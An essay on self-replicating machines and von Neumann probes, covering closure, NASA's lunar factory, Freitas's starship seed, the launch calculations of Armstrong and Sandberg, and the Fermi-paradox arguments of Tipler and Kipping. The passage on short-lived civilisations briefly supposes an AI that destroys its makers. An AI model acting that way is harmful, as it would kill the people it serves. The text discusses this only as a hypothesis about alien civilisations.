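Some people used to argue that no machine could copy itself, even in principle. To build a copy, they said, the machine would need a description of itself. But the description is part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), the report on a study that NASA sponsored in 1980, lists this objection. It also mentions the claim that machines can make only things simpler than themselves, in the way that a factory can make cars but no number of cars could make a factory.

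Von Neumann avoided the endless descriptions by dividing the machine into four parts. A constructor builds whatever a tape describes, a copier duplicates any tape without interpreting it, and a controller tells the other two when to start. The fourth part is the tape, which describes everything except itself. An interview on Web of Stories goes through the cycle:

1. The controller gives the tape to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
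2. It gives the same tape to the copier, which makes a second tape.
3. It puts the second tape into the new machine and separates the two machines.

The machine has to both follow the instructions on the tape and copy the tape. Without a copy of the tape, its offspring could not reproduce, and a machine that only copied the tape would not build any offspring. The copier ends the regress because it doesn't need a description of the tape, just as a photocopier can copy a page without interpreting it. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* points out that cells also do both, with ribosomes following the instructions in genes and separate enzymes copying them.

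Von Neumann proved that the scheme works in an imaginary world of squares, each in one of 29 states. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, describes one such machine as a box of 80 by 400 squares with a tail of 150,000 more that holds the description. The tail is over four-fifths of the total. Stevens, in *Parts closure in a kinematic self-replicating programmable constructor*, worked on a version whose parts can move and connect. A related simulation by Stevens needed 59,504 parts, of which 49,152, also more than four-fifths, were memory.

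Von Neumann described a physical version only informally. It floats in a sea of spare parts, picks them up one at a time and throws back any it doesn't need. He knew that the choice of parts could make the problem trivial. In an example from the NASA study, a robot can easily "reproduce" if it only has to put a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. Any claim that a machine has copied itself therefore depends on what parts it started with.

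### Closure

A self-copying system's closure is the share of its parts, by mass or by type, that it can make itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) divide the requirements for full closure into matter, energy and information. The system must be able to make and assemble all its parts, power all the work, and control it. It must also make enough of each part quickly enough. *Are self replicating machines feasible* adds that it must make all the tools needed to manufacture those parts.

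Adding tools can go on forever, because each new tool has parts of its own. Suppose a factory starts with N kinds of part and that making each kind requires r new kinds on average. The total is

N + Nr + Nr² + … = N / (1 − r)

provided that r is less than 1. A factory with 1,000 kinds of part ends up with 10,000 if r is 0.9, and with 100,000 if r is 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Earth's industry as a whole evidently does have a finite list, since existing machines make all the new ones, with people operating them. Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

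Raw materials present a similar problem. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own mass, using three different lists of materials:

| List of materials | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram for full closure (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything US industry used | 84 | 2,984 |
| A simpler average of US consumption, without fuel | 28 | 1,631 |
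| Their own lunar factory | 18 | 45 |

With all three lists, the factory could get more than 90 percent of its materials from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. Nearly all the digging beyond that is for small amounts of rare elements. A designer can avoid much of it by choosing common materials, or can import what is missing. Engineers call these imports "vitamins".

### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA group wanted a factory that copies itself because an ordinary one would be too slow. Freitas and Merkle describe an earlier calculation for a 100-ton plant that makes solar cells on the Moon. One such plant would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of cells. If the plant and each of its copies made one copy a year, there would be more than 1,000 plants after ten years, and they could finish the job in another six.

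In the 1980 design, a 100-ton seed lands on the Moon, and its robots spend a year unpacking it and paving the site with slabs made from melted soil. Mining robots then bring soil to a chemical plant, which separates out the useful elements. Other machines cast and cut parts, make electronics and assemble everything. A roof of solar cells covers the 120-metre-wide site and supplies about 1.7 megawatts. From then on, the seed makes 100 tons of its own components a year.

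The 100 tons and the one year were starting assumptions. According to Freitas and Merkle, the team chose the mass partly because NASA could plausibly deliver it and partly because other studies had used similar figures. The team then estimated what each subsystem would need and found that the totals fit those assumptions, but the estimates for power alone ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. Freitas and Zachary call their numbers "only crude estimates" and present the design as a proof of principle.

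They also calculated that the factory could produce more than 4 billion tons a year after 18 years, roughly the whole world's industrial output at the time. To grow that fast, every machine must help build the next one, and each new piece must start work as soon as it is finished. If each seed instead builds one copy a year, the output after 18 years is about 13 million tons a year, roughly 300 times less.

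The team aimed for 100 percent closure of matter, compared with the 90 to 96 percent targeted in earlier studies of space factories. It removed exotic elements from the design and included a chip plant, which it estimated would weigh 7 tons and use 20 kilowatts. It did not require full closure of information, because people on Earth could control the robots by radio. The team estimated that a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card.

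### A seed for a starship

Freitas designed a self-copying starship in the same year, basing it on Daedalus, a British design for an uncrewed flight past a nearby star. The starship would weigh 10.7 million tons, nearly all of it fusion fuel. After reaching another star, it would land a 443-ton seed on a moon of a giant planet. The seed would grow over 500 years into a 346,000-ton factory, which would take another 500 years to build and fuel a new ship.

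Armstrong and Sandberg summarise this as a 500-ton replicator that takes 500 years to copy itself. The second and later copies do take 500 years each, but the first takes 1,000. The long growth phase is still worthwhile, because the seed alone would need 390,000 years to build a ship.

During the growth phase, the seed doubles about every 52 years, while the lunar factory doubles every year. Freitas worked on both designs, and the difference comes mostly from the schedules he and his colleagues chose. If the starship's seed doubled every year, it would reach full size in less than ten years. Neither design is therefore good evidence of how fast a real factory would grow.

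Armstrong and Sandberg call most of Freitas's assumptions "extraordinarily conservative", and some were. He allowed 54 tons for six memory stores of about 1.1 terabytes each, and a drive of that capacity now weighs well under 100 grams. But he also assumed ore refineries ten times as productive as those in existing designs, and robots that could replace human workers one for one.

Electronics was the hardest part of the seed to make. Freitas estimated that a ton of robots would produce electronics about 1,600 times more slowly than heavy parts. The machines that make and assemble parts account for 165 of the seed's 443 tons, and nearly all of them are for electronics. Even then, half of the electronics machines would have to make more robots for the first 267 years before switching to computers. Modern computers would ease this problem because they would weigh much less than the roughly 7,600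 tons of computers Freitas allowed for the finished factory.

The choice of materials also matters. The factory would dig up almost four tons of rock a second for 500 years, about two-thirds of it to get enough molybdenum. Finding a substitute for that metal could eliminate most of the mining.

### A small probe that copies its metal parts

Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, asked how much of itself a small probe could copy with current or nearly available technology. Their probe weighs about 70 kilograms and works on asteroids, where it can land and take off with little fuel. It would make 47 kilograms of each copy from local material, or 67 percent, which they round to 70, and carry the other 23 kilograms from Earth.

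A robotic arm scoops up asteroid material, and the probe turns it into "metal clay", a metal powder held together by an organic binder. A 3D printer shapes the clay into parts, and heat burns off the binder and fuses the metal. The arm then assembles the parts. The metal would come from metallic asteroids and the binder from carbon-rich ones, so the probe may have to visit both kinds.

| Part of the probe | Made from asteroid material | Brought from Earth |
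|---|---|---|
| Control and communications | Structures, connectors, antennas, amplifiers | Computers, chips, sensors, radios |
| Power | Frames for solar panels, connectors | Solar cells, electronics |
| Printer | Mechanical parts | Circuits, cables, any lasers or optics |
| Mining equipment | Mechanical parts | Circuits, cables, electrical parts of motors |
| Propulsion | Mechanical parts | Circuits, cables, any lasers or optics |

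Asteroids contain the elements for chips and solar cells, and printers for electronics exist. But these printers weigh over 100 kilograms, more than the whole probe, while the metal-clay printer weighs 5 kilograms. A probe with an electronics printer would have to copy that printer too, which would require more mining, more power and more precise tools, each of which adds to the list of parts.

At 70 percent closure, copying saves only about 2 kilograms of launch mass per probe, because most of what the probe copies is the equipment for copying. Each copy still needs 23 kilograms from Earth, while a conventional probe with the same instruments but no mining or printing equipment would weigh 25 kilograms. Borgue and Hein estimate that launch costs break even after about 17 copies at 70 percent closure, seven at 75 percent and four at 90 percent. Their rounded masses imply about 22 copies at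 70 percent, because the first probe weighs 45 kilograms more than a conventional one and each copy saves about 2.

They thought such a probe could fly within ten years, or by around 2030. They concede that they left out detail about the copying process, so their work is best read as an estimate of which parts are feasible. They also considered AI too immature to run a larger factory, and that judgement is now more out of date than their judgements about printers and mining.

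### How imports limit growth

If a factory has closure c by mass, every ton of new machinery contains 1 − c tons of imports. One ton of imports therefore yields

1 / (1 − c)

tons of machinery. The table shows what this means for a lunar factory that starts at 100 tons and grows to a million.

| Closure | Machinery per ton of imports (tons) | Imports needed to reach a million tons (tons) |
|---|---|---|
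| 70% | 3.3 | 300,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 100,000 |
| 96% | 25 | 40,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose Earth sends 100 tons of parts a year to a factory that could double every year if it had enough parts. With 70 percent closure, the factory can keep doubling until it weighs 333 tons, and after that it adds only 333 tons a year. With 99.9 percent closure, it can keep doubling until it weighs 100,000 tons. Beyond either limit, growth can stay exponential only if the shipments also grow exponentially.

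Full closure is therefore less important on the Moon than it seems. Chips are light, so a factory could import all of them and still make well over 90 percent of its own mass. Freitas and Zachary thought it might well be cheaper to make only 90 to 95 percent of the mass on site and ship the rest.

A probe that leaves the solar system can't keep importing parts. It could carry a stock of them, but that stock would limit the total number of copies that it and its descendants could make. One ton of Borgue and Hein's 23-kilogram kits is enough for 43 copies, however the probes divide the kits. To keep multiplying from star to star, a probe needs full closure.

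### What people have built

Most working self-copying machines assemble their copies from complicated parts made by people. *Robotic self-replication* describes a robot that finds six ready-made subsystems and joins them into a working copy of itself. Freitas and Merkle report that by 2004 researchers had also run automatic replicators made of toy bricks. The assembly these machines do is far from trivial, but none of them can make a motor or a sensor. A harder goal, which Stevens describes as an open problem, is to build a physical machine that finds simple parts scattered at random and can build many other things as well as itself.

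The RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer and colleagues developed at the University of Bath, printed a set of its own plastic parts in 2008, roughly half of its parts not counting nuts and bolts. A person still had to buy the motors and circuit boards and put the machine together. This division of work is close to the one Borgue and Hein propose, except that the RepRap's owner also supplies the plastic.

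Industrial robots have helped build other robots for decades. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a factory where robots would make other robots, with only 100 human supervisors. It expected to quadruple the factory's output in five years with 200 supervisors. Freitas and Zachary saw this as an early step towards self-copying factories. But a robot factory buys its chips, steel and bearings from other companies, so it can automate most of its own work without making much progress towards closure.

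Work with materials from space is at an earlier stage. Borgue and Hein mention an object that the company Planetary Resources printed from powdered meteorite, and drills that researchers have tested on icy soil in vacuum chambers. The spacecraft Hayabusa2 brought back about 5 grams of asteroid and OSIRIS-REx about 120 grams, but one copy of the proposed probe would need at least 47 kilograms.

In 2023 the rocket company Blue Origin said it had made solar cells from simulated lunar soil, using an electric current to separate the molten soil into metals, silicon and oxygen. Solar cells are among the parts that Borgue and Hein would import. The company reported silicon more than 99.999 percent pure, which is pure enough for solar cells, but chip-makers need silicon thousands of times purer. The test addressed only the supply of materials, since the equipment came from ordinary factories on Earth.

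### Chips, purity, wear and copying errors

Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* suggests that engineers find compact self-copying machines hard to take seriously because a factory is normally much bigger than what it makes. Chips are the clearest case, since a single machine for printing the most advanced ones weighs more than 150 tons, which is more than NASA's entire seed. The seed's 7-ton plant was supposed to make much simpler chips that could control a motor or a furnace but could not run the kind of AI needed to manage a factory without help.

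Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, proposes doing without chips by 3D-printing electric motors and vacuum tubes from a short list of materials and using the tubes as a computer's switches. This should make closure much easier. But vacuum tubes are bulky. ENIAC, an early electronic computer with about 18,000 of them, weighed some 30 tons, and even the simple Intel 8086 chip has about 29,000 transistors. A factory with vacuum tubes could follow simple instructions, but it would have to rely on imported chips or on Earth for more demanding decisions.

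Purification is difficult for a small factory because chemical plants can only be made so small. The lunar design uses acid to extract elements from soil, and its engineers estimated that the smallest practical plant of this kind would weigh about one ton. The factory must also recover its acids and other chemicals or make more of them from the soil.

Wear is a serious problem only if a factory grows slowly. Freitas set aside less than 0.1 percent of the starship factory's mass a year for spares, a rate he took from Daedalus. But in the same design he gives industrial factories a maximum working life of 30 years, which implies replacing at least 3.3 percent a year. A seed that grows by 1.3 percent a year would have to produce several times as much as he planned to keep up with that, while one that makes its own mass every year could do so easily.

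Copying errors are the easiest of these problems to solve, at least for the stored plans. Freitas's factory compares two of its memory stores and consults a third if they disagree. If each store has a chance p of holding a wrong bit at any position, the chance that the vote gives the wrong answer is about

3p²

With an error rate of one in a billion, one store would contain about 9,000 wrong bits among its 9 trillion. After voting, the chance of any wrong bit would be about one in 37,000, if the errors are independent. The machines need separate checks, because a worn lathe will make inaccurate parts for the next lathe even when it follows perfect plans.

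APM would remove many of these obstacles. A nanofactory would make its processors with the same tools as its gears, so it would need no separate chip plant. It could also use very few elements, though it would still need carbon. By Freitas's figures, a factory would have to process about 2,400 kilograms of average asteroid material to get enough carbon for one kilogram of diamond, so carbon-rich asteroids would be a much better site. APM can't help build the first nanofactory, so its developers would have to solve closure for molecular machines before they could use those machines to solve it for anything else.

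If advanced robots could do everything that factory workers, miners and repair crews do, they could run the chip plants and refineries that already exist. Earth's industry already makes all its own machines, so with robots in place of its workers it could copy itself without human labor, and nobody would have to shrink a chip plant. A lunar factory could use the same robots and keep importing its chips, but a starship would have to carry a miniature version of the whole industry.

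## Calculations of how fast probes could spread, and the absence of any we can see

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe's self-replicating machinery could weigh as little as 30 grams, and calculate that a civilisation could then launch probes to every galaxy within reach using about six hours of the Sun's energy output. If spreading is that easy, another civilisation should have done it already, so the absence of visible alien probes is evidence about whether such machines are feasible.

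Armstrong and Sandberg based their guess of 30 grams for the replicator's mass on acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram, and allowed extra weight for an AI and manipulator arms. At DNA's storage density of about 9 × 10^20 bits per gram, a few grams would hold the AI and all its blueprints. They imagine the replicator landing on an asteroid, crawling about like a centipede to set out its first solar collectors, and drawing materials from the rock with something like roots.

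Copying is easier for an acorn than for a probe, because an acorn grows in soil, air and water, makes wood rather than rockets, and usually takes decades to become an oak that produces acorns. No self-copying design based on ordinary machine tools is anywhere near as light as 30 grams, so that figure depends on APM or heavily engineered life.

### Stopping at the other end

A launcher that stays at home can push the probe up to speed, but the probe has to carry its own fuel for stopping. The ratio between its mass at launch and the mass that finally arrives is

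launch mass / replicator mass = exp[artanh(v/c) / w]

where v is the cruising speed, c is the speed of light and w is the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of c. Armstrong and Sandberg use a w of 0.040 for nuclear fission, 0.084 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. For a 30-gram replicator, they end up with a 35-ton fission probe at 50 percent of light speed, a 15-ton fusion probe at 80 percent, or a 5-kilogram antimatter probe at 99 percent.

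These masses depend heavily on the exhaust speed. A fission probe that had to stop from 99 percent of light speed would weigh more than Jupiter. The 35-ton version assumes the engine releases 90 percent of the energy in its uranium, while current reactor designs could release a little over half. At 50 percent, the probe would weigh about 3,400 tons. Armstrong and Sandberg admit the 90 percent figure may be their least conservative assumption.

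The fission engine would also stop working before the probe had finished slowing down. A uranium chain reaction needs nearly a kilogram of fuel even under ideal conditions, and the probe is still moving at about 14 percent of light speed when its total mass has fallen to one kilogram. It would have to lose the remaining speed some other way, perhaps with a magnetic sail that pushes against the magnetic field of the galaxy it enters. Armstrong and Sandberg leave such sails out to keep their estimate cautious, but an effective sail could replace much of the fuel.

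Probes bound for the most distant galaxies might need almost no braking, because as the universe expands, a coasting probe gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies around it. For these trips, Armstrong and Sandberg assume a one-kilogram probe with just enough fuel for steering.

### Dust and spare probes

At such speeds a speck of dust can destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that theirs can survive the equivalent of a grenade blast, about 800,000 joules. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain a hundredth of a millimetre across carries that much energy. For one probe to arrive on average, the number to launch is

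R = exp(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. With a cross-section of one square centimetre, a galaxy 13 billion light-years away needs 31 probes, which they round up to 40. Slower probes can survive larger grains and don't go as far, so two per galaxy are enough.

If space contained ten times as many large grains, the number of probes needed would rise from 31 to about 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg worry that it would then be hard even to leave our local group of galaxies. This is too pessimistic by their own formula, because reaching a galaxy 100 million light-years away would still take only one or two probes.

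The small cross-section is harder to accept. They seem to use it for the heavier probes as well, but 35 tons of solid uranium that thin would form a rod 18 kilometres long. A thicker probe would hit more dust, though it could also survive larger impacts.

The astronomer Frank Drake (1985) discussed whether there might be centimetre-sized particles between the stars, which could destroy a spacecraft moving at only a few percent of light speed. He added that studies of meteors gave no sign of them, at least in the inner Solar System.

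### Taking Mercury apart

Launching one 35-ton probe would take as much energy as humanity now uses in about a year and a half, and the fission plan requires more than 230 million of them. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan therefore starts with building a Dyson swarm. The material comes from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Solar collectors power machines that lift rock off the planet, factories turn the rock into more collectors, and the new collectors power more lifting.

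The growth is easy to reconstruct from their assumptions:

1. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,100 watts per square metre. The project starts with one square kilometre of collectors, which yields about 3 gigawatts at one-third efficiency.
2. A tenth of that power lifts material. Each kilogram needs about 9 megajoules to escape from Mercury, so the launcher sends up roughly 34 kilograms a second.
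3. Five years of launches add up to 5.3 million tons. Half of it is usable, and the collectors weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, so it makes nearly 700 square kilometres of new collector.

Processing and positioning also take five years, so as a first approximation the collecting area grows about 680-fold in each five-year cycle. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would cover 4.2 × 10^16 square kilometres. The number of cycles needed to get there is

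ln(4.2 × 10^16) / ln(1 + 680) ≈ 5.9

or about 29 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the planet disappears in the last four. The short calculation is slightly too fast because it treats everything launched in a cycle as ready at the end of it. If every load has to wait its full five years, the job takes about 35 years.

Changing the assumptions one at a time in the short calculation gives the following results:

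| Assumption | Growth per cycle | Time for the whole swarm (years) |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 680-fold | 29 |
| Collectors weigh a tenth as much | 6,800-fold | 22 |
| Only 1% of the power lifts material | 68-fold | 45 |
| Each cycle takes ten years | 1,360-fold | 53 |
| The project starts with a thousandth of the area | 680-fold | 35 |

Because growth is exponential, errors in the energy budget have little effect on the result. Making the collectors ten times lighter saves only seven years. The length of a cycle matters much more, and the five years for processing is an assumption.

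Armstrong and Sandberg mention that cooling Mercury's core could be a problem, but do not model heat. They allow 81 megajoules per kilogram for processing and losses, on top of the 9 used to lift it. Those 81 megajoules are roughly ten times the energy needed to vaporise a kilogram of iron. If all of that became heat on Mercury during the last four years of the disassembly, the planet's surface would have to be more than twice as hot as the Sun's to radiate it away. The builders could process the material in orbit and give the factories enormous radiators, but the launchers on the ground would still have to waste very little energy.

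### When the machines must be copied too

Energy and the five-year delay are the only limits on growth in this model. The first launcher handles about a million tons of rock a year, as much as a modest mine. The model has no term for the time it takes to build a second mine, launcher or factory.

Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings. To finish in 31 years, the mines, launchers, factories and the machines that make them would all have to double about every seven months. The project would take 55 years if they doubled once a year, as NASA's lunar factory was supposed to, and 275 years if they doubled every five years. If they doubled every 52 years, like Freitas's starship seed, it would take almost 2,900 years.

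Armstrong and Sandberg assume full automation, but that does not determine how long one factory takes to build another. If a nanofactory could copy itself in hours, energy would again be the main limit, so the 31-year figure is most plausible to someone who already expects APM.

Even under the Mercury assumptions, expansion would be slower than in some forecasts. In the AI 2027 scenario, AIs launch trillions of tons of planetary material by 2035, about seven years after superintelligence. With the Mercury assumptions, launches would reach a total of two trillion tons only about 15 years after the first collectors start work, not counting the time to get the equipment to Mercury.

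### Six hours, or eleven thousand years

The finished swarm captures a third of the Sun's output, and the launchers convert half of that power into the probes' kinetic energy. The launch time is the probes' total kinetic energy divided by the power the launchers deliver.

| Braking method | Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | Galaxies targeted | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
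|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

(Armstrong and Sandberg's table gives the kinetic energy of the one-kilogram probe as 5.47 × 10^18 joules. This is a misprint for 5.47 × 10^17, the figure that their total and launch time imply.)

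The six-hour figure accounts only for the energy. To finish in that time, the launchers would have to fire 70,000 fusion probes a second. The probes, which would have to be built first, would weigh 23 billion tons in all, or about twelve years of the world's steel production. A magnetic gun that accelerated a probe at a million times Earth's gravity, far more than the electronics in an artillery shell have to withstand, would need a barrel 6 million kilometres long to bring it to 80 percent of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest lasers or particle beams as alternatives, but do not design a launcher in detail.

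The replicator's size matters even more. Launch time is proportional to its mass, so a one-ton replicator with fusion braking would need 23 years of launches instead of six hours. The 500-ton version would need between 750 and 11,400 years. These times are still tiny compared with the age of the galaxy, so aliens would still have had time to reach us. But they are very long for forecasts of the first decades after superintelligence.

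Armstrong and Sandberg write that a launch could begin within decades, but they count from when the builders already have AI and self-copying machines. They allow humans a few millennia to develop these.

### Tipler's argument

A civilisation could also start with much slower and cheaper probes. In his 1980 paper "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist" (Catalan translation, *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, 1981), Tipler proposed launching the first probes with the chemical rockets of the time. By swinging past Jupiter and firing its engine close to the Sun, a probe could leave the Solar System at about 90 kilometres a second, 0.03 percent of light speed. It would take 10,000 to 100,000 years to reach a nearby star, where it would build copies of itself or faster probes from plans in its memory.

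Tipler calculated the speed of the expanding front from the distance between stars, d, the probe's speed, v, and the time needed to make a copy, t:

front speed = d / (d/v + t)

If stars are five light-years apart, and probes travel at 5 percent of light speed and take 100 years to copy themselves, the front of the expansion advances one light-year every 40 years and crosses the galaxy in 4 million years. At chemical-rocket speed, the crossing takes about 300 million years. Each trip between stars then lasts nearly 17,000 years, so the total hardly changes whether a copy takes one year or several hundred.

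Tipler put the price of three probes at about $3 billion, roughly a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. His figure was this low because he assumed that somebody would already have developed the self-copying machine for other purposes. He relied on experts who expected such a machine, with human-level intelligence, within a century. He thought the obstacle to starting was computers, since the rockets were good enough.

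Tipler argued that a species that can build radio telescopes will soon be able to build von Neumann probes. It will have reasons to send them, because probes bring back information about other stars even if nobody lives there, while a radio beacon may go unanswered for millions of years. The probes will keep spreading after their builders die out. Since no probes are here, he concluded that no such species has arisen in our galaxy.

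*The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermis Nor a Paradox* (2016) credits Michael Hart with the first published version of this argument, in 1975, though he was thinking mainly of living colonists and mentioned robots in only one sentence. Hart estimated that travellers moving at a tenth of light speed could cross the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026).

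Even Tipler's slowest estimate is a small fraction of the galaxy's age, so his timing is hard to fault. His assumptions about machines and motives are much more doubtful. A slow probe would have to work after tens of thousands of years in space, but the longest-running spacecraft have lasted about half a century. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler goes further and assumes that an intelligent species will inevitably leave its home planet and never stop expanding.

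The absence of probes is also uncertain, because nobody could rule out a silent 500-ton machine somewhere in the asteroid belt, let alone a 30-gram one. Tipler acknowledged that advanced visitors could hide, but replied that if they had come when Earth had only single-celled life, they would have had no reason to, and their debris would fill the asteroid belt. The lack of such debris is decent evidence against careless large-scale mining, but weak evidence against a few small probes that made the copies they needed and then stopped.

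### Would anyone dare to build them?

Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in 1983. As *Cosmological thinking* (2010) recounts, they pointed out that if probes kept multiplying exponentially, the descendants of a single one could turn the whole mass of the galaxy into copies within 2 million years. They concluded that any species clever enough to build such a machine would see the danger and choose not to build it.

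This figure depends on probes that never stop copying themselves, but exploring the galaxy takes far fewer probes. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), an editorial on the dispute, describes Ellery's scheme, in which probes reach the whole galaxy in 24 generations and about a million years. If each probe makes two copies per generation, the total triples each generation and reaches 3^24, or about 280 billion, slightly more than the number of stars in the galaxy. Even the first probe, which copies itself in all 24 generations, makes only 48 copies. Ellery would give every probe a counter, like the one that stops most human cells from dividing forever, that would wipe the probe's memory at the copying limit.

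Such a counter could fail. Tipler had suggested building the controls so deeply into the program that a faulty copy would not work at all, or having colonies hunt down any probes that escaped control. He also argued that a machine with human intelligence would deserve its freedom anyway, but this ethical argument doesn't address the fear that probes would turn people into more probes.

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, compared runaway probes with cancer. Exploring the galaxy takes roughly 100 billion copying events. One human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. The comparison suggests that designers could make runaway copying rare. But cells evolved their defences over hundreds of millions of years, and a cancer dies with its host, while one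 runaway probe could keep spreading.

A stronger objection to Sagan and Newman is that their explanation works only if every civilisation refrains. Suppose each civilisation has a 99 percent chance of never launching a self-copying probe. If 100 civilisations have existed, the chance that all of them refrained is 37 percent. With 1,000, it is about one in 23,000. A shared rule could in principle hold them back, but it would be hard to agree on or enforce because a message takes up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

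Armstrong and Sandberg list several groups that might launch probes even if most of their species had no interest: enthusiasts, refugees, and governments that want to reach other galaxies before the refugees do. A civilisation might also expand as insurance against disaster, or because it fears that a rival will get there first. They see one plausible way to prevent all visible expansion, which is for an early civilisation to fill the region with unobtrusive police probes that stop anyone else from building more. This would take only a single decision.

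### Errors, predators and short lives

Probes might also fail to spread for technical reasons. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, modelled probes whose small inaccuracies make each copy slightly less accurate than the last. If every generation loses 5 percent of its function and copying stops when only 10 percent is left, the line dies out after 45 generations. With stars five light-years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light-years.

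Kowald accepts that engineers could prevent this, as living cells do, but doubts that anyone would pay for it. Good quality control makes each copy slower and more expensive to build, while the benefits come from distant stars long after the builders are dead. This reasoning is plausible for a species with human lifespans and budgets, but less convincing for an AI that expects to last indefinitely or for builders who can improve quality control at almost no cost.

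*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes preventing harmful mutations with error-correcting codes and a limit on the number of generations, but the codes protect only the plans. A better remedy for the errors Kowald describes would be to check parts against something that does not wear out, such as the wavelength of a particular colour of light, so that each generation starts from the same standard.

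Armstrong and Sandberg's method mostly avoids the problem by sending probes directly from a few places to almost every destination, so nearly every star would be only two or three generations from home. At Kowald's rate of decline, the third generation would still work at 86 percent.

Mutant probes might also start eating the others, an idea Wiley attributes to Chyba and Hand. Wiley replies that predators starting behind an expanding front would have trouble catching probes that already travel at full speed and leave in every direction. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) applies equations that biologists use for predators and prey, and also concludes that mutated probes cannot explain why we see none. Predators may make the number of probes rise and fall, but they don't normally wipe them out.

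We may see no probes because civilisations don't last long enough to launch them. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that a civilisation could launch probes within a few decades of acquiring dangerous technology, so disaster would have to destroy nearly every civilisation in that time. An AI that destroyed its makers would not obviously explain the absence of probes either, because it could launch them itself.

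### From one galaxy to all of them

If probes can cross between galaxies, builders in other galaxies could have sent them here. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. For probes launched 5 billion years ago at 99 percent of light speed, the number is 388 million.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, reduced the problem to three numbers: how often a galaxy produces a wave of expansion, how fast the wave travels, and when the first one could have started. Any galaxy that a wave reaches becomes "infected", which means that it stops producing observers like us. The share of galaxies infected by today is

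f = 1 − exp(−kλ)

where λ is the rate at which waves start in each galaxy, and k depends on their speed and the earliest starting date. The calculation allows for the expansion of the universe, which slows the waves' progress.

Suppose waves travel at a tenth of light speed and could start 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. Half the universe would then be full if only one galaxy in 240,000 had ever produced a wave. If waves could start at 4.5 billion years, one galaxy in a million would be enough. For waves close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. A λ only ten times as high would take the universe from half full to 99.9 percent full.

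One galaxy in a million is about one star in 100 quadrillion. It would be remarkable if the rate were that low just because everybody chose not to build probes. The model therefore makes explanations that depend on good behaviour much less plausible.

The absence of visible probes is weaker evidence against the idea that waves exist somewhere. If a wave had already reached us, we would not be here to ask, and in an infinite universe some gaps always remain. Kipping accepts that under one common way of reasoning about observers, our existence in a gap is little evidence of how full the universe is. Under another, which favours universes with more observers, the best guess is that 63 percent of galaxies are infected, because a higher λ means more civilisations but less room for them, and the two effects balance at that point. Philosophers have not settled which method is right.

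A fast wave would also give little warning. If one started a billion light-years away and travelled at 99 percent of light speed, its probes would arrive only about 10 million years after the first light from its launch. Looking at the sky is therefore a better test for slow waves than for fast ones. A few hidden probes would neither change a galaxy visibly nor prevent people from evolving, so neither the look of the sky nor our own existence would rule them out.

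### Hard, rare or unwilling

The expected number of launches is the product of four quantities:

launches = N × b × p × w

Here N is the number of suitable stars, b is the chance that a star produces a technological species, p is the chance that such a species can build a working probe, and w is the chance that it launches one. If nobody has launched a conspicuous probe, the product must be small, but we can't infer from this which factor makes it small.

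Builders could be rare. Tipler thought so, and cited leading evolutionary biologists who considered intelligence very unlikely to evolve even on planets with life. If b is less than one in a trillion, the Milky Way probably never had another builder, and we can't learn anything about engineering from the lack of probes. If probes can travel between galaxies, builders would have to be rarer still to explain the absence.

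Probes may be absent because they are too hard to build. Unlike choice or bad luck, a true physical barrier would stop every species, because physics is the same everywhere. The barrier could be unremarkable, such as electronics that never survive the trip or a set of machines that can make all its own parts but is always too heavy to launch. A commenter on Centauri Dreams similarly noted that nobody knows whether a sufficiently advanced probe is possible.

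The more common someone thinks probe-building civilisations would be, the more the absence of visible probes should lower their confidence that probes are feasible. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that probes are feasible, and thinks it equally likely that the galaxy has had thousands of other civilisations or none. They are also certain that, if there were thousands, some would have launched conspicuous probes if they could. The chance of seeing no probes is then 50 percent if probes are feasible and 100 percent if they aren't, so seeing none should lower this person's confidence from 90 percent to about 82 percent. If they were instead certain that there had been thousands of civilisations, they would have to conclude that probes are impossible.

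Even if astronomers found that probe-building species are common, they could infer little from the absence of visible probes about how soon after superintelligence a species builds its first one. A species that took ten years and one that took 10,000 would both have filled the galaxy long ago.

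## How fast factories could multiply, according to economic models and history

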